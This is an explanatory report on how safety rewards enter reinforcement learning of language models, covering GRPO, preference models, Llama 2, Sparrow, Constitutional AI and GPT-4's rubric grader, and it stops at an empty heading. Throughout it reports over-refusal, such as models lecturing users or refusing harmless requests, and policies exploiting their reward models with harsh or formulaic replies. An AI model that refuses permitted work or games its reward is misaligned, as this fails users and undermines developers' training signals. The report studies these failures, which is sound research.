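# From rule-based rewards to rubric and model-graded safety rewards in reasoning-model reinforcement learning

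## What a safety reward is and how it enters reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Chatbot developers use it late in building large language models, which write text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A safety reward is the part of the score that depends on whether an answer leaves out content the developer disallows and handles the request as the developer intends.

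A model has most of its abilities before reinforcement learning begins. The developer first trains it on a very large body of text, after which it can continue a passage but often fails to answer a plain question. The model then learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Reinforcement learning follows, and can train the model where example answers are lacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces its use in language models to goals that are hard to specify, such as writing a reply that a person will find good. Since OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, developers have also used it on a much larger scale to produce reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Much of the reward in that training comes from mathematics and code, and the safety reward has to work alongside it.

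### One question and four answers

Suppose a user asks which methods car thieves use most. This is a dual-use prompt because the same wording could come from a car owner or from someone who wants to steal a car. The model could answer in four ways.

- **Answer A** gives operational steps that a thief could follow.
- **Answer B** gives a general overview of common methods, with advice on preventing them.
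- **Answer C** is a short, neutral refusal.
- **Answer D** is a refusal that scolds the user for asking.

Suppose also that the developer has a safety specification, a document that defines which content is disallowed and how the model should respond. This one permits general information about crime but forbids instructions for committing it, so the developer wants answer B. All scores given to these answers in this report are invented for illustration.

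### How a score changes the model

The model in training, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes several answers to it. The answers differ because the model draws each token at random from a probability distribution. A reward model, a program or a grader gives each complete answer a single score, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with new prompts. An episode normally consists of one prompt and one answer.

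Chasing the score alone can wreck the model. Among the symptoms that Lambert lists are repeated text, switches of language and readable mathematical reasoning that arrives at wildly wrong results. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the objective in this form:

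maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward, π the policy and π_ref the reference model; E is the average over prompts and sampled answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. In practice the algorithm estimates the divergence from the sampled answers, for instance by subtracting each answer's log probability under the reference model from its log probability under the policy. An answer that is ten times more likely under the policy than under the reference model contributes log 10, about 2.3, multiplied by β. The penalty is largest when the policy favours text that is very improbable under the reference model, as degenerate text tends to be.

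Wang and colleagues report that some recent training recipes drop the penalty, including those for OLMo 3, from the research institute Ai2, and Magistral, from the French company Mistral. Lambert attributes this trend among reasoning models to longer training runs and rewards that are harder to exploit. That is a good reason when the reward comes from a program that checks math answers. A learned safety score is easier to exploit, so safety training needs the penalty's protection more than math training does.

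The algorithm still needs a standard for what counts as a high score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in earlier work on mathematics, takes that standard from the other answers to the same prompt. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, it computes an advantage for each answer i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The advantage is the answer's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. It is positive for answers that score above the mean and negative for those below it, and it determines the direction and strength of the training update. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained R1 with 16 sampled answers to each of 32 questions per step, or 512 answers per update cycle. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so a single operational sentence in an otherwise harmless overview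 can cause training to penalize the harmless sentences too.

Applied to the car-theft question, the formula gives the following results for two different groups of four answers.

| Answer | Illustrative score | Advantage when the group is A, B, C, D | Advantage when the group is B, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, operational steps | 0.0 | −1.39 | absent |
| B, overview with prevention | 1.0 | +1.39 | +0.96 |
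| C, neutral refusal | 0.6 | +0.28 | −0.58 |
| D, scolding refusal | 0.4 | −0.28 | −1.35 |

The neutral refusal has the same score in both groups, but training makes it more likely while the policy still writes operational steps and less likely once the policy has stopped writing them. The effect of a safety score under GRPO therefore depends on what else the policy currently produces. If all the answers in a group score the same, there is nothing to learn from that prompt because the numerator of the advantage is zero. The denominator is also zero, so implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of GRPO, add a small constant to it.

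Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in score into a large advantage. If four answers score 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72, the last one gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a correct answer scored 1 in a group with three wrong answers scored 0. In mathematics, a difference in score usually means that one answer is right and another wrong. When a language model does the scoring, a difference of 0.02 may be noise, which the division then amplifies. OLMo 3 and Magistral both leave out the division by the group's standard deviation, though Magistral normalises over a larger batch instead.

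Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm, trains another network to predict the final reward from a partial answer, and uses those predictions to give each token its own advantage. This network is usually about as large as the policy. PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token before computing advantages, whereas GRPO keeps the penalty as a separate term.

### Three sources of reward

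This arithmetic does not depend on where r comes from. Training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, so the choice of scorer determines what "safe" means in practice.

One source of the reward is a preference model, which learns from pairs of answers, each marked with the one that a person or an AI preferred. The usual training method fits the model's scores, r, to these choices by assuming that the probability of preferring answer B to answer D is σ(r(B) − r(D)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). This probability depends only on the gap between the scores, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred. When both answers give instructions for theft, the model still learns to score the preferred one higher, although the developer would accept neither. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more and an AI one at under a cent. His rule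 of thumb is that human data are noisier than AI data but less biased.

A verifiable reward comes from a program. For mathematics, Guo and colleagues had the policy put its final answer in a fixed format, compared that answer with the known one, and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, they ran the solution against test cases. Such checks are hard to sway with persuasive wording, but they apply to a narrow range of tasks. Even within mathematics, they left proofs out of the training data because their correctness was difficult to determine.

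The remaining source is a grader, a language model that scores an answer against written criteria. The criteria are often a rubric, a list of items that the grader checks one by one. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a museum curator's request for five obscure artefacts. Its ten items range from hard rules ("exactly five distinct artifacts") to looser principles such as clarity. The book also includes a prompt for writing rubrics on science questions. Each rubric must have 7 to 20 weighted items, with safety checks in the top category, where an omission invalidates the answer. A rubric for the car-theft question might require that the answer contain no usable sequence of steps, offer some prevention advice, and not criticise the user. Answer B would meet all three requirements, and D would fail two.

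Graders have the same faults as other language models. Lambert cites work showing that they judge inconsistently and favour their own answers over those of other models. Sources of reward can also be combined. For example, a developer can have an AI use written principles to compare answers, then train a preference model on the results. The principles then shape the reward, but no grader applies them during reinforcement learning.

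### Why safety has no answer key

A program can grade "x = 7" by comparing it with the correct answer, 7. The car-theft question has no such reference answer. Thousands of different texts could serve as answer B, and thousands more would fail the way A does while using much of the same vocabulary. A program could search for a phrase like "I can't help with that", but C and D would both contain it, and the search wouldn't distinguish A from B either.

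The right response also depends on policies that people have to decide on and write down. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, describes a content policy that distinguishes requests to generate harmful material from requests to classify it, so a model can be required to refuse to write an offensive passage but to help classify the same passage. Under the study's behaviour policy, some refusals should include a brief apology, and responses in conversations about self-harm should acknowledge the user's emotional state. These policies change as models and their users change, so a stored set of correct answers would go out of date.

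Human annotators don't automatically know the right answer either. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. Mu and colleagues attribute such problems to instructions that aren't detailed enough, so annotators rely on their own biases.

A training run that rewards only correct sums and passing tests therefore does not distinguish A from B. It might still change how the model handles such requests, since training can alter all the parameters, but the reward would not steer that change. DeepSeek's training of R1 reflects this limit, as the company added learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness to its programmatic checks despite the risk that the policy would exploit them. Guo and colleagues had observed such exploitation in large-scale training and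 had therefore kept learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks.

### Two meanings of "rule-based rewards"

OpenAI and DeepSeek both use the phrase "rule-based rewards", and they mean nearly opposite things by it.

In OpenAI's 2024 method, a rule is a sentence in ordinary language, such as "refusals should not be judgmental". A language model grades each answer by estimating whether statements about it are true, and those estimates are used to compute the reward. The judgement is explicit and easy to revise, but it can be mistaken. Answer D would lose points because the model would classify it as scolding.

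DeepSeek's rules are code, and no language model acts as a judge. Guo and colleagues add two equally weighted scores, one for the accuracy of the final answer and one for format, which requires the policy to enclose its reasoning in designated tags. For the car-theft question, these rules could check for the tags but would have nothing to compare the answer with.

DeepSeek's and OpenAI's reward systems are both called "rule-based", but only DeepSeek replaced learned judgement with mechanical checks, and only for tasks with checkable answers. "Verifiable reward" is a clearer name for DeepSeek's kind of reward, and "grader" for the language model that scores responses in OpenAI's system.

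### Unsafe compliance and over-refusal

A safety reward can go wrong in two directions. Unsafe compliance means giving content the specification disallows, as A does. Over-refusal means declining a request the specification permits, as C and D do. D also adds an insult.

A reward that guards against only one of these errors encourages the other. Suppose a reward gives 0 to any answer with disallowed content and 1 to everything else. Among answers A, B, C and D, A gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each, so training reinforces the scolding refusal as much as the useful overview. Once the model stops producing answers like A, all scores are equal and training on this prompt stops, without ever favouring B over the other acceptable answers. Across many prompts, refusing is the more reliable way to earn this reward, because a refusal almost never contains disallowed content and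 an attempt at a careful answer sometimes does. Rewarding only helpfulness has the opposite problem, because A is the answer that would most help a would-be thief.

The developer chooses how to trade the errors against each other, and that choice can differ by topic. Refusing the car-theft question fails owners who want to protect their cars, but very few people have a good reason to ask how to synthesize a nerve agent.

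Early chat models often refused harmless requests. Lambert describes a user who asked how to kill a Linux process, that is, stop a program, and received a lecture on the ethics of harming "processes or any other living being". Anthropic's Claude 2.1 declined a similar request about Python processes in 2023. Lambert cautions against blaming the training method for such failures, since the instructions given to deployed models and each team's decisions about data and how cautious its model should be all played a part.

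## Safety rewards learned from human comparisons: Anthropic in 2022 and Llama 2 in 2023

In 2022 and 2023, safety rewards usually came from a preference model trained on human choices. Two such systems are documented in detail: an assistant that Anthropic described in April 2022, and Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in July 2023. Their developers have since replaced both models, and later reward designs added written rules, partly because of problems that these two systems exposed.

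### Anthropic's two kinds of conversation

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker picked one of two answers, and the conversation continued from that answer. In helpfulness conversations, workers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In red-teaming conversations, they tried to provoke harmful output and picked the *more harmful* answer, and training then treated the other answer as the better one.

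Anthropic's researchers did not define harm for the workers, who used their own intuitions. The researchers hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. Early in the project, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. When the researchers later compared their own judgements with the workers', the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

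The first round of data collection produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Later rounds, which used stronger models, added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-teaming comparisons. The preference model's training data therefore contained few examples of a good model handling a hostile user.

### From choices to a score

The σ rule that links a preference model's scores to people's choices is called the Bradley–Terry formula and comes from 1950s statistics on paired comparisons. Written out for two answers y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt x, it is

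P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Suppose the model scores the neutral refusal to the car-theft question (answer C) at 1.2 and the operational steps (answer A) at −0.8. The gap is 2, so the predicted probability that a person prefers C is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the worker's choice. If the worker chose C, the loss is 0.13 and the scores barely move. If the worker chose A, the loss is 2.13 and training pushes the two scores towards each other.

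Anthropic trained a single preference model on both sets of comparisons and used its score directly as the reward in PPO, minus a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, which kept the penalty below 0.1, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. They also saw "no good reason" to use the raw score as the reward, and suspected that penalising bad behaviour more heavily might work better. A heavier penalty might help because the gap between two scores reflects how often people prefer one answer to the other, not how much damage the worse one could do. If people prefer a refusal to a crude insult 95% of the time, and prefer a refusal to a bomb recipe just as often, the insult and the recipe score equally far below their refusals.

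A policy could also exploit the score. To measure this, the researchers split the comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. Both models' scores for the policy rose together up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the policy scored higher on the model it was trained against than on the other, which suggests it was exploiting that model's quirks.

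### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Preference models trained only on helpfulness data or only on red-teaming data each did far worse than chance on the other set of comparisons. Random guessing would score 50%, so each model had learned something that was systematically wrong for the other set. A helpfulness-only model, for example, will tend to rank answer A above the refusal because A is the most helpful reply to a thief.

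Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data helped, especially in large models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight of the harmlessness data from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that the model may first identify the kind of request and then apply the matching standard, and that large models are better at identifying the kind of request.

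At an earlier stage of the project, many of the policies trained on these scores gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who had expressed mild displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Replying "I can't answer that" to a red-teaming prompt is probably enough to get a very good score, and learning when to give that reply is easier than learning to be useful.

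Anthropic's researchers wanted something closer to a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. A model could hardly learn this from their labels, because workers had always picked the worse answer. The data contained plenty of information about what to avoid and very little about what an excellent reply looks like, particularly after the first turn. The labels could even work against a good answer, as in the car-theft question. A red-teamer choosing between the overview with prevention advice (B) and the bare refusal (C) would probably mark B as more harmful because it contains some information about theft. Training would then raise the score of the refusal.

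Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly fixed the evasiveness. Workers rated the final model very helpful, and it was much harder to provoke into harm than a model trained only for helpfulness. To reduce evasiveness further, the researchers planned to have workers pick the *best* answer in red-teaming conversations, but early trials had gone badly because people found it confusing to try to provoke harmful answers while rewarding harmless ones. Anthropic's next method, described in *Constitutional AI* (2022), kept human comparisons only for helpfulness.

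### Why Meta trained two reward models

Meta collected far more data than Anthropic. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1.4 million comparisons, gathered in weekly batches and mostly about helpfulness. For safety, annotators wrote a prompt meant to elicit unsafe behaviour and then chose the *safest* answer, the reverse of Anthropic's instruction. Under their written guidelines, a good answer should deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks, and then offer further information if possible.

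Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because it expected the tension between the two aims to confuse a single model, which would have to pick the better answer and also distinguish hostile prompts from ordinary ones. The results only partly support this choice. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons, the gap was smaller, with the safety model at 64.5% and the helpfulness model at 62.8%, perhaps because the helpfulness model's training data also included safety comparisons. The safety model was much more reliable when annotators had called one answer significantly better, which is where accuracy mattered most, and agreed with them 94.3% of the time in those cases.

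Wang and colleagues note that the standard PPO pipeline already holds four models in memory (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the network that predicts rewards), and Meta's second reward model adds a fifth.

In 35% of Meta's safety pairs both answers were unsafe, which a comparison alone cannot show. Annotators had therefore labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and Meta added a loss term that trained the safety model to predict those labels. The added term raised the share of unsafe answers the model caught from 73.0% to 90.4%, with a cut-off of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and improved its accuracy at ranking pairs by less than one percentage point.

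### Which score counts

Llama 2's reward for an answer is one score or the other, never a blend:

- If Meta has tagged the prompt as one that might elicit unsafe answers, the safety score counts.
- If the answer's safety score is below 0.15, the safety score counts whatever the prompt.
- In all other cases the helpfulness score counts.

Meta then converted the chosen score from the 0-to-1 scale to an unbounded one, normalised it and subtracted the KL penalty. For the early versions of Llama 2-Chat, Meta used the reward only to select the best of several sampled answers for further fine-tuning. It introduced PPO in the last stage.

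On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. A higher threshold would have caught more of them, but it would also have overridden the helpfulness score for more harmless answers. When an unsafe answer scores above the threshold, the safety score replaces the helpfulness score only if the prompt was tagged.

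Applied to the car-theft question with illustrative scores, the rule gives these rewards before normalisation:

| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward if the prompt has the tag | Reward if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, operational steps | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B, overview with prevention | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| C, neutral refusal | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
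| D, scolding refusal | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The threshold blocks answer A whether or not the question is tagged. Tagging moves B from a clear first place to below both refusals. The scolding refusal loses almost nothing for its tone. Meta's safety test prompts include a question about starting a car without a key, so this question would probably have been tagged.

B's low safety score is plausible. Meta published an answer that explains how a Ponzi scheme works and ends by warning that such schemes are illegal. It scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Under the rule, its reward would be 0.98 without the tag and 0.21 with it. Anthropic's model sorted requests inside the network. Meta moved part of that sorting to a label on the prompt, which is easier to inspect but ignores the answer.

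### What more safety data did

To test whether safety data reduces helpfulness, Meta fine-tuned six variants of the model on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness samples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. As the share of safety data rose, the average safety score increased and the very unsafe answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed flat. Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, so they measure how well the variants met the standard those models had learned and would not reveal faults in that standard.

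A separate test did find that adding safety data increased false refusals. Meta trained a classifier to detect refusals and ran it on responses to ordinary helpfulness prompts and to 210 borderline prompts, which were harmless but contained alarming words. False refusals rose from 0.006% to 0.05% on the ordinary prompts (from one case to eight) and from 15% to 27% on the borderline prompts. The model trained on all the safety data refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, on the grounds that crack is a dangerous and illegal drug.

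Some of the published scores suggest that the safety reward model was part of the problem. In one prompt, the user asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invites her out for a slice. The variant without safety data accepted cheerfully, and its answer scored 0.58 for safety and 0.84 for helpfulness. The variant with all the safety data declined and lectured the user about respectful language. Its reply scored higher for safety, at 0.70, but only 0.04 for helpfulness. When the tag makes the safety score the reward, training favours a lecture like this one. Average helpfulness stayed flat despite such cases because borderline prompts are rare in ordinary use.

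### Harm as a constraint

Llama 2's rule switches between two scores, whereas Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, maximised helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. They trained a reward model R on helpfulness choices and a cost model C on harmlessness choices and safe-or-unsafe labels covering 14 categories of harm, so that C is positive for harmful answers. The policy maximises the average of R − λC, and the weight λ rises during training when average cost exceeds the limit and falls when it is below. After three rounds, harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on their evaluation prompts, and human ratings of helpfulness rose. Seven fixed values of λ all gave a worse balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Because the limit applies to the average, very safe answers can offset a dangerous one, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback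 with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method does not guarantee that the trained model meets even this limit. In later theoretical work, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training to satisfy the constraints, as well as the final one.

### Changing the standard means relabelling

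In all three designs, the labels define what counts as a safe answer. Developers can adjust other settings without relabeling, such as the mix of prompts, Llama 2's threshold and the cost limit in Safe RLHF. These settings control how much the safety score counts, but not what the reward model scores as safe.

If Meta had decided in late 2023 that general information about car theft was fine and scolding was not, it could have rewritten its guidelines in an afternoon. But only annotators read the guidelines, and the reward model had learned from the choices they made under the old version. To change the scores of B and D, Meta would have had to find the affected comparisons in its safety data, pay people to judge them again, retrain the safety model and repeat the reinforcement learning. Labels also reflect preferences that nobody chose, such as OpenAI's annotators favouring a US hotline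 number. Once someone notices such a preference, removing it takes the same work.

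## Written rules enter the reward: Sparrow, Constitutional AI and GPT-4

Between September 2022 and March 2023, DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each described a way of putting written rules into the safety reward. All three gave the rules to a language model, though not always at the stage of training where this would have made the most difference. Meta gave its Llama 2 guidelines only to annotators.

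### Sparrow: one question per rule

Sparrow was a research chatbot from DeepMind that could search Google for evidence. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, gave it 23 rules. DeepMind's public announcement, *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), quotes two: "don't make threatening statements" and "don't make hateful or insulting comments". Others covered possibly harmful advice and claims to be a person. The researchers called the rules preliminary and based them on existing studies of language harms and talks with experts.

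People supplied two kinds of data. In some conversations, participants picked their favorite of several answers to the same question, and these choices trained an ordinary preference model. In others, participants tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule, and raters judged whether it had. The researchers collected 14,576 of these adversarial dialogues.

Asking about one rule at a time gives raters a much narrower task than Anthropic's crowdworkers had earlier that year, when they used their own judgment to pick the more harmful answer. Answer D, for example, refuses the car-theft question but scolds the user. A rater asked only whether it insults the user can mark it down without first deciding whether the refusal makes up for the tone. The label also applies to one answer on its own, like the safe-or-unsafe labels that Meta later added to its comparisons.

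The adversarial dialogues trained a second reward model, which received the text of a rule along with the dialogue and estimated whether Sparrow had broken that rule. Because the rule was part of the input, one network could handle all 23. During reinforcement learning, the two models' scores were added together:

reward = normalised preference score + (1/n) · Σᵢ rule scoreᵢ

Here n is the number of rules, and a higher rule score means a violation is less likely. Normalising rescales the preference score to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the rule scores is the weak point because, with 23 rules, a one-point drop on a single rule lowers the total by only 0.04. An answer that badly breaks one rule and keeps the other 22 can therefore still outscore other answers if people like it. Mu and colleagues, whose own method came two years later, point out that nobody fitted Sparrow's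 combined reward to make sure it ranked answers correctly.

After training, participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, and DeepMind reports that the original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. The 8% covers only violations of these rules in English, so it excludes over-refusal and any harms the rules left out. In a sample conversation, Sparrow refuses to explain how to hotwire a car, saying it was trained not to give advice that could lead to breaking the law. A rule that broad would probably also forbid the overview with prevention advice (answer B).

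### Constitutional AI: a model does the comparing

Sparrow still needed people to judge every violation. In December 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* used no human labels for harmlessness. Its "constitution" is a short list of principles in plain English, which the researchers admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way.

Training began with a supervised stage. A helpful-only model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, then criticised its answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, repeating the process four times. When a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an invented app. In its revision, it called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The critiques were often wrong. In an exchange about shoplifting, the fourth critique was that frank talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, though nothing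 in the question suggested a child was involved. The revisions were still generally less harmful, and the researchers used them for supervised fine-tuning.

The principles then entered the reward in five steps:

1. The SFT model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 red-teaming prompts. People had written 42,496 of these prompts and a language model the rest.
2. A separate feedback model, normally one with no training beyond next-token prediction, read the conversation, both answers and one of 16 principles drawn at random. One principle asked which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
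3. The researchers took the log probabilities that the feedback model gave to naming the first or the second answer, and normalised them into a preference.
4. A preference model learned from these AI comparisons together with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.
5. Reinforcement learning used that preference model's score, with the same settings as Anthropic's earlier assistant.

In step 3, if the two log probabilities are −0.4 and −1.6, the first answer's share is e^−0.4 / (e^−0.4 + e^−1.6), or 0.77, and the preference model trains towards 0.77 instead of 1. These soft labels worked much better than hard ones. The researchers suspect this is because the feedback model's probabilities were a fairly good guide to how often it was right.

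Anthropic's researchers applied the principles before reinforcement learning started, in a process they describe as distilling a model's reading of the principles into the preference model. The preference model's input was only the conversation, so its score for an answer doesn't show which principle the score came from. Suppose the feedback model compares the overview (B) with the neutral refusal (C). It might prefer B with probability 0.8 under the "wise, ethical, polite and friendly" principle, and 0.4 under one that cares only about avoiding harm. If the two principles come up equally often, the preference model's best prediction is 0.6, so two clear principles that disagree about B produce a mild preference for B that follows neither of them.

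Blending labels from many principles gave a more robust preference model than using labels from one. Mu and colleagues object more to how vague the principles were. An instruction to choose the less harmful answer leaves the definition of harm to the feedback model, but a developer with a detailed content policy wants to set that definition itself. Mu and colleagues also warn that distillation can lose part of what the rules specify.

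The researchers also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. The written reasoning usually named a winner, so the labels came out close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them drifted towards extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped every label to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 99% corresponds to a score gap of about 4.6 between the two responses, and a label of 60% to a gap of only 0.4. Clamping may help because it keeps the direction of each judgement but trains the preference model towards a much smaller score gap, so the policy has less to gain from extreme responses.

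Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. The new models were also almost never evasive, whereas evasiveness had been the main complaint about Anthropic's earlier assistant. But the test favoured the new models, because crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The human labels used to train the comparison models were collected before that instruction was introduced, and had probably rewarded evasiveness. A comparison with a model trained on new human labels, collected under the same instruction, would have been fairer. A separate model, which predicted people's harmfulness ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, rated both kinds of model as less harmful as training progressed. The safest conclusion is that AI labels could replace human labels for harmlessness.

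The policy also learned to exploit its new reward. With too much training, it became too harsh towards users or added the same comforting phrases to most replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model answered no, explained why, and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The researchers reworded some principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive answers, which seemed to help.

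### GPT-4: a rubric inside the training loop

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Most of its training after the text-prediction stage followed the usual method of example answers, a reward model built from human rankings, and PPO. The resulting model could still give advice on committing crimes, but refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) partly attributes this behavior to underspecified instructions to the people who ranked answers.

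OpenAI addressed this with what it called a rule-based reward model, a grader that was GPT-4 itself, prompted to classify answers without special training or worked examples. It received the policy's answer, a human-written rubric and, optionally, the user's prompt. The rubric in the report's main example has four classes, and each of the car-theft answers clearly fits one. OpenAI also published a longer rubric with 18 options, under which one of the answers is harder to classify.

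| Answer | Class in the four-way rubric | Nearest option in the 18-way rubric |
|---|---|---|
| A, operational steps | Disallowed content | Advice or instructions for wrongdoing |
| B, overview with prevention | Safe non-refusal | No harmful content, or descriptive content about wrongdoing |
| C, neutral refusal | Refusal in the desired style | Apology and statement of inability, with no reasons |
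| D, scolding refusal | Refusal in an undesired style | Partial refusal that passes judgement on the request |

B is a problem because the longer rubric counts even neutral, descriptive content about wrongdoing as "contains harmful content". The grader must judge whether a general account of how thieves work belongs in that category. But the rubric is very precise about refusals. The simplest refusals must apologise in the first person singular, without using "we" or mentioning safety or OpenAI's policies. A reply about self-harm must acknowledge the user's feelings and encourage them to seek help, but must not give a phone number.

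The grader had to write the letter of its choice before its explanation. Because a language model produces text from left to right, the explanation could not influence the classification, though it could help a researcher find a badly worded option. Anthropic, by contrast, had tried having a model reason before giving a verdict.

A class did not have a fixed reward, because the same class could be right for one prompt and wrong for another. OpenAI used the grader on a subset of training prompts, which its models and human reviewers had sorted into content categories. The policy could earn a reward for refusing prompts known to request harmful content and for *not* refusing prompts known to be safe. The car-theft question would therefore earn C the reward if it was in the harmful group, or B if it was in the safe group. A dual-use prompt doesn't belong in either group, so this design has the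 same difficulty as Llama 2's tag, because someone decides how to treat the question before the policy responds.

To cover the border between the groups, OpenAI had its models rewrite disallowed requests into prompts that were as similar as possible but asked for nothing disallowed. It used the graders to check that the policy did not refuse these prompts. A policy that had merely learned to refuse any prompt containing alarming words would receive less reward on them.

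OpenAI added the grader's signal to the human-trained reward model's score, and the two could conflict. If human rankings had trained the reward model to favor long, apologetic lectures, a small bonus for a short refusal would not change which answer scored higher. OpenAI therefore rewrote some of the conflicting ranking data and calculated weights for the grader's signal large enough to override the reward model's unwanted scoring. It also added synthetic examples of the desired refusal style to SFT. Without them, the policy might rarely have produced such refusals, leaving reinforcement learning few to reward.

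Three safety results compare GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5:

- GPT-4's tendency to respond to requests for disallowed content was 82% lower.
- It handled sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, in line with OpenAI's policies 29% more often.
- On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings taken from the web, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

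These are large improvements, but they don't show how much the grader contributed. GPT-4 was already a more capable model, and OpenAI had also filtered erotic text from its training data, gathered data from more than 50 expert testers and collected new human rankings of attempts to get round the model's safeguards. OpenAI credits the combination. Isolating the grader's effect would have required training a second GPT-4 with everything except the rule-based reward, and the report has no such comparison.

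### Who reads the rules during reinforcement learning

Suppose again that a developer decides that general information about car theft is fine and scolding is not. With human comparisons, the developer had to pay people to relabel data. Under Anthropic's method, the developer rewrites a principle and the feedback model relabels the pairs without human labour. The developer must still train a new preference model before repeating reinforcement learning, because the old one learned the old principles during training and does not take principles as input.

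Sparrow is hard to classify. Its rule model took the text of a rule as input each time it scored an answer, so the developer could type in a new rule. But the model had learned to recognise violations from people's judgements about the original 23 rules, and it might well misapply a rule it hadn't been trained on. Mu and colleagues class Sparrow with the methods that distil rules into training data, which seems right when the policy changes substantially.

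With GPT-4's grader, a new rubric applies to the very next answer. The developer still has to run reinforcement learning again, and perhaps recalculate the weights, but doesn't need new labels or a new reward model. OpenAI built on this in 2024, when it split its rubrics into yes-or-no propositions with fitted weights. This kind of grading requires an extra run of a large language model for every answer, and it makes the wording of the rubric matter far more. When one of Anthropic's crowdworkers misjudged an answer, tens of thousands of other comparisons diluted the mistake, whereas GPT-4 can misread a line of the rubric the same way in every answer it grades.

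## OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards of 2024

GPT-4's grader assigned each answer to a single class by assessing its content, tone and helpfulness together. In 2024, Mu and colleagues introduced Rule-Based Rewards, a method that splits this assessment into small yes-or-no questions and uses a fitted formula to combine the results with an ordinary reward model's score.

According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including in GPT-4o mini, and planned to keep using them. This use must include the simpler grader of 2023. The published experiments used research models and a simplified policy, so their results describe the method rather than any product.

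### From a policy to a response type

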